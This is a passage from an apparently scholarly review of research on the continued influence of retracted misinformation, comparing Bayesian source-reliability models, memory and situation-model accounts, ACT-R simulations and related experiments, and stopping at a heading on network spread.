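
Here that gives 0.68 × 0.90, or 0.61. Someone who reports the same trust but a belief of 0.82 has counted the belief twice. The test assumes that an unreliable fact-checker's denial is uninformative. People who suspect a cover-up, like the suspicious agent in the warehouse network, could justifiably hold a belief above 0.61, so the researcher would also have to ask about their suspicions.

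This calculation does not depend on how well-founded the original belief was. An agent whose 90% confidence came from a rumour would lower its trust in the fact-checker by the same amount, and would be equally correct by this standard. A simulation has an advantage over an experiment here because the modeller knows which beliefs are true and can count how often the rule protects a false one.

Pilgrim and colleagues argue that the shortcut of updating belief and trust separately after each message can also lead to double counting, even when people have no wish to protect a belief. In their example, Alice has no view on vaccines until her neighbour Bob starts telling her every week that they are dangerous. Suppose her belief that they are dangerous starts at 0.50, she thinks Bob is 30% likely to be reliable, and she hears him four times. Her belief rises to 0.89 with full Bovens–Hartmann updating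 and to 0.95 with the shortcut. A news report that she considers 70% likely to be reliable then says vaccines are safe. Her belief falls to 0.58 with the full calculation but only to 0.78 with the shortcut, which also leads her to trust the news less.

None of this shows whether people distrust a source because its message is unlikely or because it is unwelcome. Thaler designed an experiment to isolate the second reason. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on topics such as crime and climate change, giving a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Each then received a message saying that the true answer was above or below their number. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they had to judge which. Because they thought both directions were equally likely, neither message conflicted with their beliefs, and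 a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source from it.

Participants rated messages that favoured their party as 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages that went against it. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics, and ratings on neutral topics fell in between. If the ratings centre on 50%, a message that favours the participant's party gets an undeserved likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in its favour, much smaller than the 5.67 in the warehouse example. Political motives would need a much larger effect than this to make simulated agents ignore strong evidence.

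Thaler, however, inferred people's motives from their party rather than assigning them. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that only an experiment that changes what people want to believe can separate motivation from Bayesian updating, and that nobody has yet done this cleanly. For the warehouse owner, that would mean changing the terms of his insurance while keeping the evidence about the fire the same. If his trust in the police then changed, his beliefs about the fire couldn't explain it.

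## Continued influence as a reasonable response to conflicting sources

*The rational continued influence of misinformation* (Desai, Madsen and Pilditch, 2020) argues that continued influence can be good reasoning, although most explanations treat it as an error. A reader of the warehouse story knows only that one source blamed gas cylinders and a later one denied it, while the story's writer knows that the retraction is correct.

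Their argument starts from two premises. The informant and the retractor are both fallible, so a denial doesn't settle the matter. The retraction also comes after the claim, so the retractor may be reacting to the claim as well as to the facts. Given these premises, Bayes' theorem can require an agent to end with a stronger belief in the claim than it started with. In an earlier conference paper, *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, they say their opponents assume both that people should always drop old information in favour of new and that people know the retraction is true.

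### What the warehouse agent should believe

The warehouse agent initially gave gas cylinders a 30% chance, then raised it to 71% after hearing the claim from an informant it considered 70% likely to be reliable. If an equally reliable retractor denies the claim, and would deny it half the time when unreliable, the agent returns to 30%, so Bayesian updating does not justify continued influence in this case.

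A less reliable retractor, with a reliability of 0.4, has a 30% chance of denying the claim if the claim is true and a 70% chance if it's false. Its denial is weaker evidence than the claim was, and the agent's belief in the claim falls only to 0.51.

The retractor can also be just as reliable as the informant but prone to denials. Suppose that an unreliable police spokesman, once an embarrassing claim is public, denies it 80% of the time whatever the truth. Imagine 10,000 fires like this one:

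- Gas cylinders cause 3,000 of them. The informant blames cylinders in 85% of these, or 2,550, and the spokesman denies it in 24% of those, or 612.
- Something else causes the other 7,000. The informant blames cylinders in 15% of these, or 1,050, and the spokesman denies it in 94% of those, or 987.

The agent has heard a claim and a denial, so it must be in one of 1,599 cases. Cylinders are to blame in 612 of them, so its belief that cylinders are to blame should be 0.38. The informant is reliable in 504 of the same cases (0.32) and the spokesman in 735 (0.46).

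The table also includes a retractor with the opposite habit. This retractor tends to repeat what others have said, so when unreliable they deny the claim only 20% of the time.

| Retractor | Final belief | Informant's final reliability | Retractor's final reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability 0.7, denies 50% of the time if unreliable | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Reliability 0.4, denies 50% of the time if unreliable | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
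| Reliability 0.7, denies 80% of the time if unreliable | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Reliability 0.7, denies 20% of the time if unreliable | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.77 |

The agent finishes above 0.30 whenever the claim is stronger evidence than the denial. This follows mathematically. The disagreement is about whether the claim is also the stronger evidence for readers of these stories, and whether that is why they keep using it.

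### Are the sources fallible in the right way?

Some readers doubt retractions. Ecker and Antonio describe a 2010 study in which Guillory and Geraci asked participants why they thought someone had issued the retraction. Most said it was to correct a mistake, but a sizeable minority suspected a cover-up, and those participants relied more on the original claim. O'Rear and Radvansky reported evidence in 2020 that continued influence may occur only in people who don't believe the retraction. If that were generally true, other theories would have little left to explain.

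The trouble is that fallibility applies to the informant too. To justify continued influence from fallibility alone, the reader has to consider the retractor less reliable than the informant, and many experiments suggest the reverse. In Johnson and Seifert's original warehouse study, the claim came from nobody in particular and the retraction from a police officer investigating the fire. Ecker and Antonio note that this retraction had no effect at all. For a Bayesian agent to stay at 0.71, it would have to think the officer equally likely to deny the claim whether or not it was true, which is a very low opinion of the police. (The retraction did have some effect when Connor Desai and Reimers reran the study.)

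Believing a retraction doesn't always reduce reliance on the original claim, either. An earlier study by Ecker and colleagues found that people who believed the retraction relied on the claim as much as people who didn't, though the sample was small. The students in Ecker and Antonio's study, as described above, also kept relying on claims whose retractions they had given the highest credibility ratings.

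Hey and colleagues interpret the rational account as predicting continued influence only when the informant is more credible than the retractor. Because they also found it with equally credible sources, they conclude that rational updating explains part of the effect and memory error explains the rest. Their conclusion seems sensible, but the result is less of a problem for Desai and colleagues than it appears. In the table, an equally reliable retractor who is prone to denials leaves the agent's belief at 0.38. Equal credibility therefore rules out rational continued influence only if readers also treat the sources as independent.

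### Does the retraction depend on the claim?

Nobody would issue a retraction of a claim that had never been made. The researchers' 2019 paper represents this dependence in its Bayesian network with a link from the first report to the second, and concludes that continued influence is irrational only if the sources are entirely independent.

Continued influence can be rational even when the sources are independent, since an independent retractor with a reliability of 0.4 leaves the agent's belief at 0.51. Dependence can also make a retraction more convincing. The retractor who tends to repeat others is just as dependent on the first report as the spokesman who tends to deny it, but his denial lowers the agent's belief to 0.16. He has gone against his habit, which suggests that he is reliable and knows something. A journalist who contradicts a story that all her colleagues are running is more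 convincing for the same reason.

So the argument works only if readers believe that an unreliable retractor would be more likely to deny the claim than an unreliable informant would have been to make it. This is plausible for a company accused of negligence, but less so for a newspaper, which has a reputation to protect and would probably prefer not to admit an error.

The effect is also limited in size. Even if an unreliable spokesman always denies the claim, the agent's final belief is 0.42. The claim had raised its belief by 41 points, and this kind of dependence can justify keeping at most 12 of them if the retractor is as reliable as the informant. The agent would have to distrust the retractor to keep more.

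In the basic Bovens–Hartmann model, a source that both makes and retracts the claim loses all its credibility, so the agent's belief returns to exactly 0.30, however prone to denials the source is. Continued influence is justified in this case only if the model allows reliable sources to make mistakes. Desai and colleagues asked their participants how often even a reliable source would get something wrong, so the participants could allow for such mistakes.

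### Is the reader doing what Bayes' theorem requires?

If both premises hold, it follows only that some remaining belief in the misinformation is justified. A reader might still have the right amount of belief for the wrong reason.

Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2021), in *Retractions*, removed the sources from the problem. Participants saw balls drawn from a box and put back after each draw. One was the "truth ball", and participants had to judge whether it was blue or yellow. The rest were "noise balls", with equal numbers of blue and yellow. Participants saw the colour of each drawn ball but not which kind it was. After some draws, they either saw another draw or learned whether an earlier one had been the truth ball. Learning that it had been a noise ball was the retraction.

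If the box holds the truth ball and four noise balls, a blue draw raises the chance that the truth ball is blue from 50% to 60%. A retraction, which reveals that this draw was noise, should bring the chance back to 50%, and so should a new yellow draw. But participants' beliefs moved only about half as much after retractions as after new draws. Someone who returned to 50% after the yellow draw would typically have come down only to about 55% after the retraction.

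Participants in this experiment had no police spokesman to distrust. For the rational account to explain the result, they would have had to doubt the experimenters' retractions more than the experimenters' draws. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that confirmation bias doesn't explain the result either, because they show that no updating rule can fit it while treating a retraction like any other equivalent evidence. They attribute the result to the complexity of retractions. A yellow ball is direct evidence about the truth ball, but to use the information that the third ball was noise, participants had to recall its colour and work out what it had contributed. They took longer over retractions and answered less accurately and less consistently. They did better when the retraction concerned the most recent draw, because they could go back to their previous answer.

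Distrust and complexity can produce almost the same final belief. If the warehouse agent trusts the retractor fully but gives the denial only half its proper weight in log odds, its final belief is 0.505. If the agent instead considers the retractor only 40% reliable, its final belief is 0.510. No experiment could distinguish these agents by their final beliefs alone, and either rule would fit average beliefs equally well. Gonçalves and colleagues accept that some published cases of continued influence could be consistent with Bayesian updating. They also deliberately excluded memory and motivation from their task, so their result doesn't show that complexity is the main cause elsewhere.

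Another test is whether readers revise a belief when they learn late how reliable a source is, as a Bayesian agent should. If the warehouse agent has returned to 0.30 and then finds out that the retractor was only 40% reliable, it should move up to 0.51. In the 2026 experiment by Hey and colleagues, readers who learned about the sources only after reading each statement did nothing like this. At the end, with the descriptions in front of them again, they rated the journalists as more credible than the bloggers, much as the other readers did, but they hadn't applied the difference to the claim. Forgetting may have contributed, since the final test came after a 45-minute delay. Hey and colleagues relate the result to the mental account of events that readers build as they go, but it is also a problem for the view that readers are doing Bayesian calculations.

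### Four news reports and 101 readers

The research behind the rational account did ask people for the figures needed for a calculation. In the 2019 paper, 101 participants recruited online read four short news reports, one of them about a road accident that a police officer attributed to a drunk driver. In one group, the source of the claim later retracted it; in another, a different source retracted it; and the third was a control group.

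Before reading, participants rated how reliable they expected the sources of the claims to be. They also gave six conditional probabilities per report, such as how likely an unreliable source was to make a false statement. After reading, they used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with inferences based on the claim, and then stated directly how likely the claim was to be true and how reliable each source was. The researchers put the average answers into a Bayesian network for each report and compared its output with what participants had said.

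In the fitted networks, the contradiction lowered the estimated reliability of both sources, the retractor's more than the informant's, so belief in the misinformation did not return to its starting point after the retraction. In the warehouse example the informant fares worse, but only because the claim seemed unlikely at first. If the agent's prior had been 0.50 instead of 0.30, the denial-prone spokesman would have ended with a reliability of 0.30 and the informant with 0.49. Given the participants' own assumptions, some continued influence was therefore the right response.

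Participants showed continued influence on the inference questions, where both retraction groups agreed with the inferences more than the control group did for all four reports. But the probabilities they stated were lower than both the control group's and the networks' starting value. According to the paper, people apparently *should* have continued to rely on the misinformation and did not. Participants also lowered their ratings of both sources after a contradiction, as the networks predicted, but they did not lower the retractor's rating more than the informant's. The data were about seven times more likely if the two sources' final ratings were equal than if they differed.

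This is odd support for the rational account, which is about degrees of belief. When the researchers measured belief directly, they didn't find the remaining influence of the misinformation that they had set out to justify. It appeared only in the inference ratings, which may not measure belief. In six experiments with 1,446 participants, *To be continued* found that people often used misinformation they recognised as misleading, and said they did so because it was relevant and explained things. Such a person could give the drunk-driver claim a probability of 10% and still agree that the police should run more breath tests.

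The comparison group is also a problem. All three groups read the same fifth sentence, which corrected the claim for those who had seen it, but the controls had seen no claim to correct. They therefore resemble a retraction-only baseline, and compared with that baseline, even a Bayesian agent that has completely undone the claim shows continued influence. Independent, equally reliable sources would also be expected to produce the higher inference ratings, so the ratings don't favour the dependence premise.

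Elsewhere, the paper treats the control group as people who had read a single report that nobody contradicted. It takes their final belief, removes the effect of that report with Bayes' theorem, and uses the result as the starting belief for the other two groups, who were never asked for theirs. The two descriptions of the control group are hard to reconcile. If the controls had read no claim, the calculated starting belief is too low. Stated belief ended below the baseline on either description, so the finding that it showed no continued influence still holds, but the exact size of the gap between participants and the networks isn't very reliable.

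In her doctoral thesis, *(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation*, Connor Desai (2018) had called the effect a tenuous claim based on a small set of unrepresentative scenarios, and recommended modelling it formally. For this experiment, the researchers piloted eight news reports and chose the four with the largest effects. That is a reasonable way to make sure there is an effect to model, but it means that the size of the effect here is weak evidence of its size in news reports generally.

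### One sample, two readings

The 2020 article has the same three researchers and also has 101 participants, so it very probably reports the same experiment. Its summary sounds much more favourable. Desai and colleagues write that, on aggregate, participants endorsed the assumptions that make continued influence rational, showed the standard effect and appropriately lowered their ratings of the contradicting sources. The summary doesn't mention that participants' stated beliefs fell below the model's predictions.

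The two accounts are compatible if "the standard effect" means the effect on inference ratings, the usual measure. The 2019 paper gives more weight to stated probability, where the prediction failed. Both accounts are fair, but stated probability is more relevant to an argument about what people ought to believe.

The later article also reports results for individuals, which support its theory less well. Many participants endorsed the assumptions required for rational continued influence, but very few could carry out the full update. This isn't surprising, because the count of 10,000 fires involved two possible causes, two sources and two kinds of reliability, and few people do such a calculation in their heads while reading about a car crash.

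Group averages can easily hide such failures. Suppose half the readers consider the police 95% reliable and the other half 45%. The average is 70%, and a network fitted to it returns belief to 0.30. But the trusting readers should finish at 0.06 and the distrustful ones at 0.48. If all of them instead returned to 0.30, regardless of their own opinion of the police, the group would match the network even though no reader's final belief was consistent with their own assumptions.

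The Bayesian network is therefore better as a standard for judging readers than as a description of how they think. A simulation in which every agent does the full calculation might reproduce a group's average and still misrepresent nearly everyone in the group.

### A bribery accusation and its denial

Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado, in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction* (2025), avoided several of these problems by asking each person for a starting belief and fitting a separate network to each person. They recruited 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans in the US. Participants read about Henry Light, a fictional politician running for re-election. One prosecutor accuses him of taking a bribe, and another later says that no bribery took place. The story described Light as a Democrat, as a Republican or without stating his party.

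Participants gave the probability that Light had taken the bribe at three points: before the accusation, after it and after the denial. Each time, they also rated the prosecutor's reliability and estimated how likely a reliable or an unreliable prosecutor would be to report a bribe, both if Light had taken one and if he hadn't.

The accusation raised belief by 7.5 points when Light belonged to the participant's own party, 7.9 when he belonged to the other party and 8.7 when the story named no party. After the denial, belief was within 3 points of where it had started in all three conditions, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Participants were more willing throughout to believe that Light had done wrong when he belonged to the other party. Sanna and colleagues had expected party to affect how much belief changed, but they detected no such effect.

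Participants revised their beliefs more cautiously than their networks predicted. In both party conditions, belief after the accusation was significantly lower than participants' own estimates implied, but after the denial the gap was no longer significant. The networks predicted individual beliefs only roughly. Predicted and stated beliefs had a correlation of 0.51, so the networks accounted for about a quarter of the variation between people.

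Participants also rated the accuser about 18 points lower than they had rated prosecutors in general when Light was from their own party, and 10 points lower when he was from the other. This could be motivated reasoning, as Sanna and colleagues suggest, but the drop was also about 18 points when the story named no party, so participants were easier on those who accused the other side rather than especially hard on those who accused their own. Sanna and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't require motivated reasoning. Participants thought a bribe less likely from their own party's politician, and a surprising accusation should lower a source's reliability under the Bovens–Hartmann formula.

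This experiment is encouraging for the argument of Desai and colleagues in one respect, because people do seem able to weigh one fallible source against another. When two prosecutors of similar standing contradict each other, belief returns to where it began, as it does for the warehouse agent when the retractor is independent and equally reliable. The Usher Institute's *Belief updating in the face of misinformation* (2025) summarises four other experiments by Sanna and Lagnado in which people also took account of the reliability of both the source of the misinformation and the source of its retraction.

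But an experiment that found no continued influence can't show that continued influence is rational. This one also didn't test the dependence premise, because its network has no link between the accusation and the denial. Even the absence of an effect is uncertain, because the rise was only 8 points. If one-fifth of it had remained, as with the likability ratings in two of the experiments by Mickelberg and colleagues, the effect would have been less than 2 points, too small to detect with about 65 people per condition. Participants also stated their beliefs directly and repeatedly, and never answered inference questions, the measure on which the 2019 experiment found its effect. They had just answered several questions about how an unreliable prosecutor might behave, which newspaper readers rarely think about.

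Sanna and colleagues caution that consistency isn't the same as rationality, which applies to this whole line of work. A reader convinced that prosecutors always lie can update flawlessly from that assumption and still end up believing nonsense. By asking people for their assumptions, researchers can check whether their conclusions follow, but not whether the assumptions were sensible.

An experiment could test the dependence premise by varying it. Two groups would learn that the police spokesman is reliable 70% of the time. One group would also learn that, when he is unreliable, he denies any embarrassing story, and the other that he tends to repeat whatever the papers have printed. If readers reason as Desai and colleagues propose, the same denial should leave the first group at 0.38 and the second at 0.16 in the warehouse example.

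## Continued influence as a product of memory and mental models

A Bayesian agent has access to both messages whenever it calculates, but people who read the warehouse story have to answer from memory. Most psychological explanations of continued influence start from that fact. According to the retrieval account, readers store both the claim and the retraction but later recall the claim without the retraction. According to the model-updating account, readers never fully revise their situation model, the mental representation of an event and its causes that they build as they read.

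According to the retrieval account, a familiar claim comes to mind automatically, but recalling its retraction takes effort and can fail. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* lists several ways this can happen. The reader may confuse the source of the claim with the source of the correction, may have linked the two messages too weakly, or may recall the claim without the "false" tag the correction attached to it.

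The model-updating account dates from the first experiments on continued influence, which Wilkes and Leatherbarrow published in 1988. People may find it hard to remove a retracted claim from their mental model of an event, or may avoid doing so because it is uncomfortable to leave the event unexplained, as the warehouse fire would be without the gas cylinders. Hey and colleagues note that continued influence is stronger when the claim is central to explaining the event, and weaker when the retraction supplies another cause, such as arson, though even then it often doesn't disappear.

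The memory and mental-model accounts can both be true, and they can produce the same average answer. Suppose one agent recalls the retraction 75% of the time. It gives the gas-cylinder claim a probability of 0.30 when it recalls the retraction and 0.71 when it doesn't, so its answers average 0.40. A second agent always recalls the retraction but has only partly revised its situation model, so it answers 0.40 every time. A reminder of the retraction just before the questions would lower the first agent's average to 0.30 but leave the second agent's unchanged. The first agent's answers would also vary more from question to question.

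The recall questions at the end of the warehouse experiments are directly about the retraction, so a correct answer doesn't show that the person thought of it a few minutes earlier, when explaining the fumes.

### Attempts to separate the accounts

Brain imaging has given conflicting evidence on whether continued influence arises from model updating or memory retrieval. Sanderson and colleagues describe a study by Gordon and others in which activity in regions that integrate information differed between retractions and other statements while people read them, but not when they later retrieved them. That favours the model-updating explanation. A follow-up study found no such difference during reading and pointed to retrieval instead.

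Sanderson and colleagues tested whether changing rooms between a claim and its retraction affects continued influence. People become worse at recalling what they learned in one room after they walk into another, so the researchers predicted that the move would make the claim and retraction harder to connect and leave the situation model less fully revised. In the first experiment, 112 students read both halves of a report in one room or changed rooms in between. One room had landscape posters, a dim lamp and an air freshener, and the other had bare white walls. The move made no difference. In a second experiment, with virtual rooms, it reduced continued influence, contrary to the prediction. The researchers suggest that the move may have made the retraction easier to retrieve relative to the claim, which would favour the retrieval account.

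Differences between people haven't helped much to explain continued influence either. If it comes from poor updating, people who are good at updating working memory should be less influenced by misinformation after it is corrected. One study suggested they were, but *Executive function and the continued influence of misinformation* reports that attempts to replicate the result failed.

### Chunks, activation and chains

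To build a simulation, a theorist must specify how a memory gets stronger and what happens when two memories compete. Hough and Larue (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Test Hypotheses for a Misinformation-related Effect*, simulated readers in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture (a general computer model of the mind with separate modules for functions such as vision, memory and goals). They presented an earlier version in 2024 in *Exploring Memory Mechanisms Underlying the Continued Influence Effect*.

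ACT-R stores facts as chunks, which in these simulations are pairs of words. In one story, the footballer Emil Larsson is believed to have tested positive for performance-enhancing drugs. The claim becomes three chunks ("Emil-Larsson tested", "tested positive" and "positive performance-drugs"), and the denial becomes five, including "Emil-Larsson not-engaged" and "not-engaged performance-drugs".

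Each chunk has an activation, which determines how likely the agent is to retrieve it:

activation = ln(*t*₁^(–*d*) + *t*₂^(–*d*) + …) + *β* + noise

Here *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the seconds since each use of the chunk, *d* is the rate of decay (0.5 in all the simulations) and *β* is a constant. If several chunks match what the agent is looking for, it usually retrieves the most active one. An agent can't retrieve a chunk whose activation is below a threshold, which Hough and Larue set at zero.

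A claim's advantage from frequent use outlasts a retraction's advantage from being recent. Suppose an agent read a claim two minutes ago and its retraction 30 seconds ago, and stored each as one chunk. Ignoring noise, the retraction's activation is higher by 0.69. An hour later the difference is only 0.01, because the chunks are then nearly the same age, at 3,630 and 3,720 seconds. If the agent had also used the claim 100, 60 and 20 seconds before the first comparison, the claim's activation would be higher by 1.09 at that point and by 1.38 an hour later.

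After reading the story, the agent goes over it by linking chunks into chains. It retrieves a chunk at random, say "tested positive", and looks for one that ends with "tested". That takes it back to "Emil-Larsson tested". When it can't go back any further, it works forwards, through "positive performance-drugs" to "performance-drugs suspended" and "suspended no-pay". Then it starts another chain. Every retrieval counts as a use, so chunks that belong to many chains become more active. When nothing is left to retrieve, the agent summarises the story by giving the chain around its most active chunk.

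The chains are linked by matching words rather than meanings. "Not-engaged performance-drugs" ends in "performance-drugs", as the accusation does, so the denial also leads to suspension without pay. Hough and Larue had planned to use ChatGPT to split the stories into pairs, but its behaviour changed, so they wrote most of the pairs by hand. In their published list for this story, the club's new signing replaces the club president, but in the story he replaces Larsson. That may be a slip only in the list, but a system that matches words exactly cannot detect it. They acknowledge that how they split the text greatly affects what the agents do.

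### Three variants

The Memory variant works as just described, with *β* set to 2.5. Its agents mark each chunk they retrieve and can't use it again while going over the story, which prevents endless loops but cuts some chains short.

Updated-memory clears these marks after every chain and starts a chain from each chunk in turn, so well-connected chunks are used far more often. It also sets *β* to zero and drops a step in which the agent looks for other chunks with the same first word.

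Memory-affect adds emotion to the Memory variant. Its agents remember a message better if the words are negative and arousing or if the source is credible. Each word has a reward equal to its arousal times (1 − pleasantness), with both measured from 0 to 1, and the source has a reward based on people's ratings of it. The activation equation gains two terms, "valuation" and "arousal", with weights of 2 and 1. With the published settings, valuation equals the latest reward, and so does arousal, because rewards are never negative. The two terms therefore act as one, adding three times the latest reward.

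Hough and Larue associate the Memory and Memory-affect variants with the retrieval account, and Updated-memory with the mental-model account because its more complete chains make a more coherent account of the story. The association is loose, since no variant represents causes, so none can have a gap where a cause used to be, and none removes a claim. In all three, the claim and the correction compete through activation. Hough and Larue say they matched the variants to the theories after building them and didn't design any of them to represent either account. They developed Updated-memory to fix the broken chains.

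### How well they fit

The researchers compared the three variants with two sets of human data. For the first, they divided the average activation of the claim's chunks by the sum of the claim and correction averages, then compared this share with the same share calculated from people's belief ratings. For the second, they compared how much a correction lowered the claim's activation with how much it lowered people's agreement. The errors below are root mean squared errors (RMSE), roughly the typical gap between a simulated average and a human one.

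| Variant | Error, six source conditions | Correlation, six source conditions | Error, climate claims | Correlation, climate claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated-memory | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Memory-affect | 0.10 | –0.09 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Memory | 0.12 | –0.32 | 0.24 | 0.88 |

The six source conditions come from Ecker and Antonio's first experiment. One condition had no retraction, and the other five had retractors of varying quality. Trustworthy retractors reduced reliance on the claim, while untrustworthy ones barely did. Updated-memory had the smallest error, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. A simulation that gave the overall human average for every condition could also have a small error while missing every difference between retractors.

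Only Memory-affect could take the quality of a source into account, and it didn't fit best. Its simulated beliefs had a correlation of –0.09 with people's beliefs across the six conditions, so the two didn't rise and fall together. The best-fitting variant treats a retraction from a trusted expert exactly like one from an untrustworthy amateur, so it can't explain the effect of credibility, which the experiment was designed to measure.

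When Hough and Larue compared the stories instead of the sources, the errors were in the same order (0.04, 0.05 and 0.10). Memory-affect had the highest correlation here, 0.65, which would make sense if some stories are more upsetting than others, but the correlation wasn't significant either (*p* = 0.24).

The climate data come from *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* (Bruns, Dessart and colleagues, 2024), in which 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland each read a misleading article about climate change or COVID-19 vaccines. Some first read a "prebunk", which warned about common misleading techniques, and others read a "debunk" afterwards, which also rebutted the specific claim. Half of these messages named the European Commission as their source. Across both topics, the messages roughly halved the odds of strongly agreeing with the false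 claim, and debunks did slightly better than prebunks. Naming the Commission made no overall difference.

Hough and Larue used the 2,614 participants who read about climate change. The high correlation of 0.93 for Updated-memory rests on only four averages (prebunk and debunk, each with and without a named source). With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and this one had *p* = 0.07. A simulation could come close to this correlation by making debunks work better than prebunks, which the activation equation tends to do anyway because a debunk is more recent. A variant that ignores sources can also fit these data more easily because participants took little notice of the source.

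Memory-affect fit the climate data closely, with an error of 0.07, but only after the modellers changed its settings. For Ecker and Antonio's stories, the reward for a word could be as high as 10, and the reward for a source was no higher than 1.4. For the climate articles, the reward for a word was at most 1, and the reward for the Commission was 5. Words could therefore matter much more than sources in the stories, but mattered much less than the Commission in the climate articles. If the modellers have to reverse that balance for each new dataset, the variant can't predict how much credibility will matter in the next one.

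Neither dataset includes people who never saw the claim, so the simulations fit how far corrections reduce belief, not continued influence as psychologists define it. The agents also can't answer inference questions, which Hough and Larue found too complex for the current version. Updated-memory's success is therefore weak evidence for the model-updating account. The results do support the more modest idea that a story's wording and connections affect how well a correction works.

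### Learning about the source too late

Hey and colleagues tested the model-updating account more directly, by measuring situation models and controlling when readers learned about the sources. Their 435 participants read that a pharmaceutical company had poisoned a river by dumping chemical waste, and later that no evidence incriminated the company. The sources were again reliable journalists or unreliable bloggers. The early-disclosure groups read a description of each source just before its statement. The late-disclosure groups saw only a name at first, and read the description after answering questions about the statement.

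Those questions measured the situation model. Readers answered the same nine questions after the claim and again after the retraction, covering topics such as the health risk of drinking the water and the likely legal consequences. Most of the questions were open-ended, and raters who didn't know the hypotheses scored each answer from –2 (strong disagreement with the claim) to +2 (strong agreement). In a separate test with 127 people, the nine answers together perfectly identified who had read the claim, the retraction or neither. After 45 minutes of other tasks, participants in the main study rated six statements based on the claim, such as that the company should take responsibility.

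Credibility affected the final ratings only when readers learned about it early:

| Standardised effect on continued influence | Early disclosure | Late disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| More credible informant | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| More credible retractor | –0.32 | –0.05 |

Neither late effect was statistically significant, and the data were five to six times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

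This is a problem for a purely retrieval-based account because all the readers had seen both descriptions long before the final ratings. If credibility works when people recall the messages, for example by prompting them to check where a statement came from, it should have had some effect in the late groups. The model-updating account predicts the actual result, since those readers had built their situation models before they found out who was speaking.

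The retrieval account could still hold if late readers had forgotten the descriptions by the time of the test. Hey and colleagues think this highly unlikely but can't rule it out, because they didn't ask readers to recall who had said what. Their result is also compatible with theories in which credibility affects how strongly people store a message. In the Memory-affect variant, the agent attaches the source's reward to a chunk while reading, so a description that arrived later would presumably have little effect. This agent could therefore show the same pattern without a situation model in Hey and colleagues' sense.

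The situation model measurements give more support to the updating account. In the early groups, a credible informant led readers to build the claim more firmly into their first situation model, and this accounted for the informant's effect on the final ratings. In both the early and late groups, readers whose situation model still contained more of the claim after the retraction showed more continued influence 45 minutes later. This doesn't quite prove causation, because the researchers measured the situation models but didn't manipulate them directly. For example, someone who already distrusted drug companies would tend to blame the company on both occasions.

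Three results remained unexplained. The retractor's credibility had a total effect of –0.32, but only –0.08 of it went through the situation model that readers had after the retraction. The other –0.24 was a direct effect on the final ratings, which the updating account doesn't predict. Readers may have remembered the retractor's credibility separately and used it at the test, but then it's unclear why they didn't do the same with the informant's credibility, or with either source's credibility in the late groups.

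In the early groups, the original situation model also predicted the final ratings about as well as the revised one did, even after the researchers controlled for the revised one. Readers seem to have kept the old version alongside the new one and drawn on both. Hey and colleagues relate this to the Knowledge Revision Components framework, in which people can't delete stored information, and old and new information compete for activation. This seems similar to the competition between chunks in ACT-R, which makes the two accounts harder to distinguish.

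The third puzzle is that in the late groups, the original situation model predicted neither the revised model nor the final ratings. Early information about the sources may have helped readers revise in an orderly way, while readers who got it late may have each made sense of the contradiction in their own way. Yet the overall level of continued influence was the same in the early and late groups.

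Readers who knew nothing about the informant accepted the claim about as readily as those who knew he was a reliable journalist. To match these results, a simulated agent should treat an unknown source as credible and keep its belief when it later learns that the source is not credible, whereas a Bayesian agent would revise it.

### Keeping the simplest explanation

Both memory accounts treat continued influence as a failure to revise or recall something. *To be continued* proposes that people can have the retraction in mind and still prefer the claim because it explains more. Its participants often used claims they recognised as misleading. Under this proposal, called Dynamic Inference Optimization, people trade off the effort of thinking against their uncertainty about what happened. They prefer the claim when it gives them a clear explanation for little effort.

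The proposal describes uncertainty as entropy, which measures how widely a person's probabilities are spread. As an invented example, suppose a reader considers four possible causes of the warehouse fire and gives gas cylinders 85% and the others 5% each. The entropy is 0.85 bits. If a retraction lowers gas cylinders to 10% and raises the others to 30% each, entropy rises to 1.90 bits, close to the maximum of 2. If the retraction also blames arson, and the reader gives arson 85% and the other causes 5% each, entropy falls back to 0.85 bits. This would explain why naming an alternative cause helps, and it gives a measure of the gap described in the model-updating account.

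After the experimenters debriefed the participants, continued influence fell most among those who had identified the claim as misleading, as might happen if they had been using it knowingly for the task. The stakes also seem to matter. The Psychologist describes an experiment by Hamby and colleagues in which readers relied less on a retracted claim about citrus drinks when the patient in the story didn't recover. Hamby and colleagues suggest that people try harder to understand the causes of bad outcomes accurately. If so, they may also be more willing to accept an incomplete story.

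Research on explanations in general is less encouraging. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* found that people's bias towards explanations with fewer causes disappeared when the complex explanation was described more accessibly, so people may prefer explanations that are easy to process rather than ones with fewer causes. *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* goes against the other half of the trade-off, concluding that people use simplicity to judge explanations accurately, not to save effort.

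A good test would separate low entropy from low effort, which usually go together. After reading the warehouse story, one group would get a retraction that blames arson. A second group would get a retraction that also leaves a single likely cause, but a technical one that is hard to follow, such as static electricity igniting vapour from a faulty valve. A third would get several equally likely causes that are easy to understand. The third group should rely on the original claim most if uncertainty explains its continued influence, whereas the second group should if effort does. Putting some readers under time pressure would also help, because this should strengthen the preference for saving effort.

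Researchers could also measure each reader's entropy by asking, before the retraction, how likely each of the other causes would be if the cylinders weren't to blame. Measuring what readers believe after the retraction would be misleading, because those who still believe the claim will have low entropy for that reason alone. Readers who rate the other causes as equally likely would face the most uncertainty if they gave up the claim. If they gave it up as easily as readers with one obvious alternative, the entropy half of the proposal would be wrong.

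## Networks: how false claims and corrections spread between agents

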